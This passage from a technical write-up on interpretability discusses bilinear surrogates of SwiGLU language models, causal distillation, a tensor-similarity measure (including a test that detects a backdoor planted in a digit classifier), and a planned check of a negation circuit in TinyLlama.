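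Another of their experiments needed no bridge. They found that a sparse model estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Predicting an error that a researcher would otherwise have been unlikely to look for is a convincing test. Still, a shared error doesn't prove a shared mechanism, since other methods of counting brackets could also fail on long lists.

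A bridge should be easier to build for a bilinear surrogate, which has the same number of layers and the same vector size as its original. A researcher could run both models on the same text and fit a linear map between their activations at each layer. If the surrogate's directions work as well in the original unchanged as they do after mapping, fine-tuning has probably preserved the coordinates. The map should stay linear, because a more flexible one could perform part of the computation itself. It should also be fitted on different text from the test, or it might memorise the behaviour.

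### Training the surrogate to respond like the original

Causal distillation adds a requirement to ordinary distillation: the surrogate must also respond to interventions as the original does. For a single layer f and its bilinear replacement g, the additional loss could be

L_int = E‖[f(x + d) − f(x)] − [g(x + d) − g(x)]‖²

where d is a change to the input. For whole models, the researcher would make the same change inside both and penalise the divergence between their final predictions. Gao and colleagues' hybrid runs are a related approach, because they require parts of the two models to work together. Ameisen and colleagues also suggest training replacement models directly for faithful mechanisms, though they haven't tried it.

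For the single SwiGLU unit with Gaussian inputs, the best slope for the linear gate under this loss is the average slope of SiLU when the changes d are small. By Stein's lemma, ordinary regression on the outputs gives the same slope, so the new loss changes nothing in this case. It could help where activations aren't Gaussian, or where several layers have to adapt together.

A linear gate can't respond to changes in its input as SiLU does. The fitted gate has a constant slope of ½, while SiLU's slope ranges from about −0.1 to 1.1. With a standard normal gate pre-activation, the best bilinear unit misses 18 per cent of the original's mean squared output but 34 per cent of its mean squared response to small changes in that pre-activation. A surrogate can therefore reproduce outputs fairly well and still predict the effects of interventions badly.

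A surrogate trained on interventions needs to be tested on new ones. If training included adding feature directions to layer 9, success on similar changes there shows only that training worked. Removing features, or combining two that training changed only separately, would be a better test.

### Repeating the conversion

If a negation circuit appears in layer 9 of one converted model and in layer 12 of another, at least one conversion doesn't match the original. Converting the same model several times is an easy way to reveal such conflicts. The runs should differ in the training text, its order, and the method of removing the gate function. A finding that appears with only one text source probably comes from that source.

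Pearce and colleagues similarly compared separately trained image classifiers. For models of the same size, the top eigenvectors for each digit had average cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, and the similarity was generally higher between larger models. Repeated conversions should give results at least as similar, because they all start from the same pretrained weights, but nobody appears to have measured this.

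Comparing eigenvectors one at a time can be misleading, because when two eigenvalues are almost equal, a tiny change in the weights can rotate both eigenvectors while barely changing the interaction matrix. Comparing the weights directly can also mislead. Exchanging the gate and up rows of the two-input unit leaves its bilinear output the same for every input, yet the weight lists before and after the exchange have a cosine similarity of only 0.82.

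Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, proposed a measure that avoids both problems. Their tensor similarity compares the functions that two sets of weights define. For two bilinear layers without biases, let Qₖ and Pₖ be their interaction matrices for output k, and let tr be the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Define

⟨Q, P⟩ = Σₖ [2 tr(QₖPₖ) + tr(Qₖ) tr(Pₖ)]

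Tensor similarity is then

⟨Q, P⟩ / √(⟨Q, Q⟩ ⟨P, P⟩)

The numerator is the average dot product of the two layers' outputs when the inputs are independent standard normal variables. The formula gives this average exactly, without running data through the layers. The ratio lies between −1 and 1, and it equals 1 only if one layer's output is a positive multiple of the other's for every input. It is 1 in the example with exchanged rows. For deeper networks made only of such layers, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compute the ratio layer by layer to avoid writing out the very large tensor for the whole network.

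They tested whether the measure could detect a hidden change in a bilinear classifier of house-number digits. During training, they stamped a small black diamond on 10 per cent of the images and labelled those images as 9. The classifier learned to label 96 per cent of stamped images as 9, while its accuracy on clean images remained normal. They compared versions of the model saved before and after this training. Their score was the average similarity between versions from the same period minus the average similarity between versions from different periods, so a higher score means the measure separates the two periods better.

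| Measure | Separation score |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of the weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on stamped images | 0.62 |

Outputs on stamped images separated the periods best, but that comparison requires knowing about the diamond. Tensor similarity detected the change without that knowledge. When a conversion is repeated, tensor similarity could reveal differences between the surrogates that appear only on unusual inputs.

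### Why tensor similarity can't compare a surrogate with the original

The measure needs a finite table of coefficients for products of inputs. A bilinear layer has one, but a SwiGLU layer doesn't, because SiLU isn't a polynomial. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say their main limitation is that the measure works only on tensor-based networks. Their language experiment used a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs, and replaced the softmax with a multiplication of two attention patterns. In a converted TinyLlama, the measure would apply only to individual MLP layers.

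Tensor similarity allows an indirect comparison of each layer. It compares the surrogate's layer with the even part of the original's layer, which is bilinear. A low score would mean that retraining has considerably changed the layer's interactions, or at least the directions that represent them. A high score would mean that the surrogate preserves the even part, but the comparison does not cover the odd part.

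That omission limits how closely the surrogate can match the original. For the single unit with standard normal inputs, the even part accounts for 70.3 per cent of the mean squared output. The outputs of a bilinear replacement without biases therefore can't have a cosine similarity above √0.703 ≈ 0.84 with the original's outputs, even if the replacement's tensor similarity to the even part is 1.

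Tensor similarity assumes standard normal inputs, so it gives every input direction equal weight. In small tests by Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, its correlation with the similarity of actual outputs was above 0.9 for eight of nine input distributions. The correlation fell to 0.61 for the ninth, where one input was always −10 and many weights had no influence on the answer. Language models use some directions much more than others, so a researcher should also compare the surrogates' outputs on real text.

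Agreement among surrogates rules out accidents of a particular conversion run, but even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that a finding holds for the original model. Errors caused by conversion will recur in every run, because each run removes the same nonlinearity, starts from the same weights, and must compensate for the same missing computations. If the original relies on closed gates, all the surrogates might replace that mechanism with the same new one. Likewise, removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 would disable its confidence neurons every time.

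### A hypothetical test of a negation circuit

In this invented example, a researcher converts TinyLlama and finds a circuit in MLP layer 9 that resembles the one Pearce and colleagues found in their TinyStories model. The input direction s represents an expectation of a negative word, n represents a negation, and the output direction r raises positive words relative to negative ones. s and n are perpendicular unit vectors. The interaction matrix Q for r has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.6 and −0.6, with eigenvectors (s + n)/√2 and (s − n)/√2, so sᵀQn = 0.6.

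In layer 9 of the original model, adding 2s and 2n together should therefore raise the output along r by 2 × 2 × 2 × 0.6 = 4.8 more than the sum of their separate effects. Before running the test, the researcher writes down the layer, the directions, the strengths and a criterion for success. The criterion might be that this extra increase averages at least 2.4 over new prompts and is positive on nine out of ten. The exact threshold is a matter of judgement, but it shouldn't depend on the result.

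The prompts come in pairs, such as "The soup was cold and the bread was stale. The meal was very" and the same text with "not" in place of "very". The researcher first checks whether the original model favours a negative word after "very" and a positive one after "not". If it doesn't, there is no behaviour to explain. The researcher then performs the four-run test on a few hundred prompts, once with s and n unchanged and once after translating them with a linear map fitted on unrelated text.

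For comparison, the researcher repeats the test with 200 other pairs of feature directions from layer 9 that vary about as much as s and n. If the real pair were no different from these, it would have only about a 0.5 per cent chance of ranking first among the 201. Neighbouring layers and the fine-tuned control provide further comparisons.

A successful result would show that layer 9 can combine the two features, but not that the model uses this ability. The researcher therefore also removes the n component from the layer's input and measures the whole model's predictions. On prompts ending in "not", "good" should become less likely relative to "bad", by about as much as in the surrogate. On prompts ending in "very", little should change. Swapping layer 9 between the two models should preserve the switch to positive words in both.

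| Result in the original | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The interaction is near 4.8, the controls are near zero, and removing n weakens the switch to positive words | The circuit transfers |
| The interaction is near 4.8, but removing n changes nothing | The layer can do the computation, but the model doesn't need it or other layers compensate |
| The interaction has the right sign but varies widely between prompts | The original's gates control the circuit, so the eigenvectors describe it only in part |
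| Layer 9 shows no interaction, but another layer does | Conversion moved the computation |
| The fine-tuned control shows the interaction, but the original doesn't | The new training data created or strengthened the circuit |
| Control pairs do as well as s and n | The test disturbed the layer without testing the circuit |

The first result would confirm that this circuit transfers to the original model for this kind of sentence. The fourth and fifth would refute the circuit as an explanation of the original's layer 9, even if the surrogate predicts text well. In the second case, repeating the removal with attention frozen, and then with later MLP layers fixed as well, would help show whether other parts of the model compensate.

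One confirmed circuit is weak evidence about the surrogate's other circuits, especially if the researcher picked it because it looked striking. Testing a random sample of findings would give a better estimate of how often they hold in the original model. If 18 out of 20 passed, the success rate for similar findings would probably lie between 68 and 99 per cent. The surrogate would then be a useful source of hypotheses, but each important finding would still need its own test.
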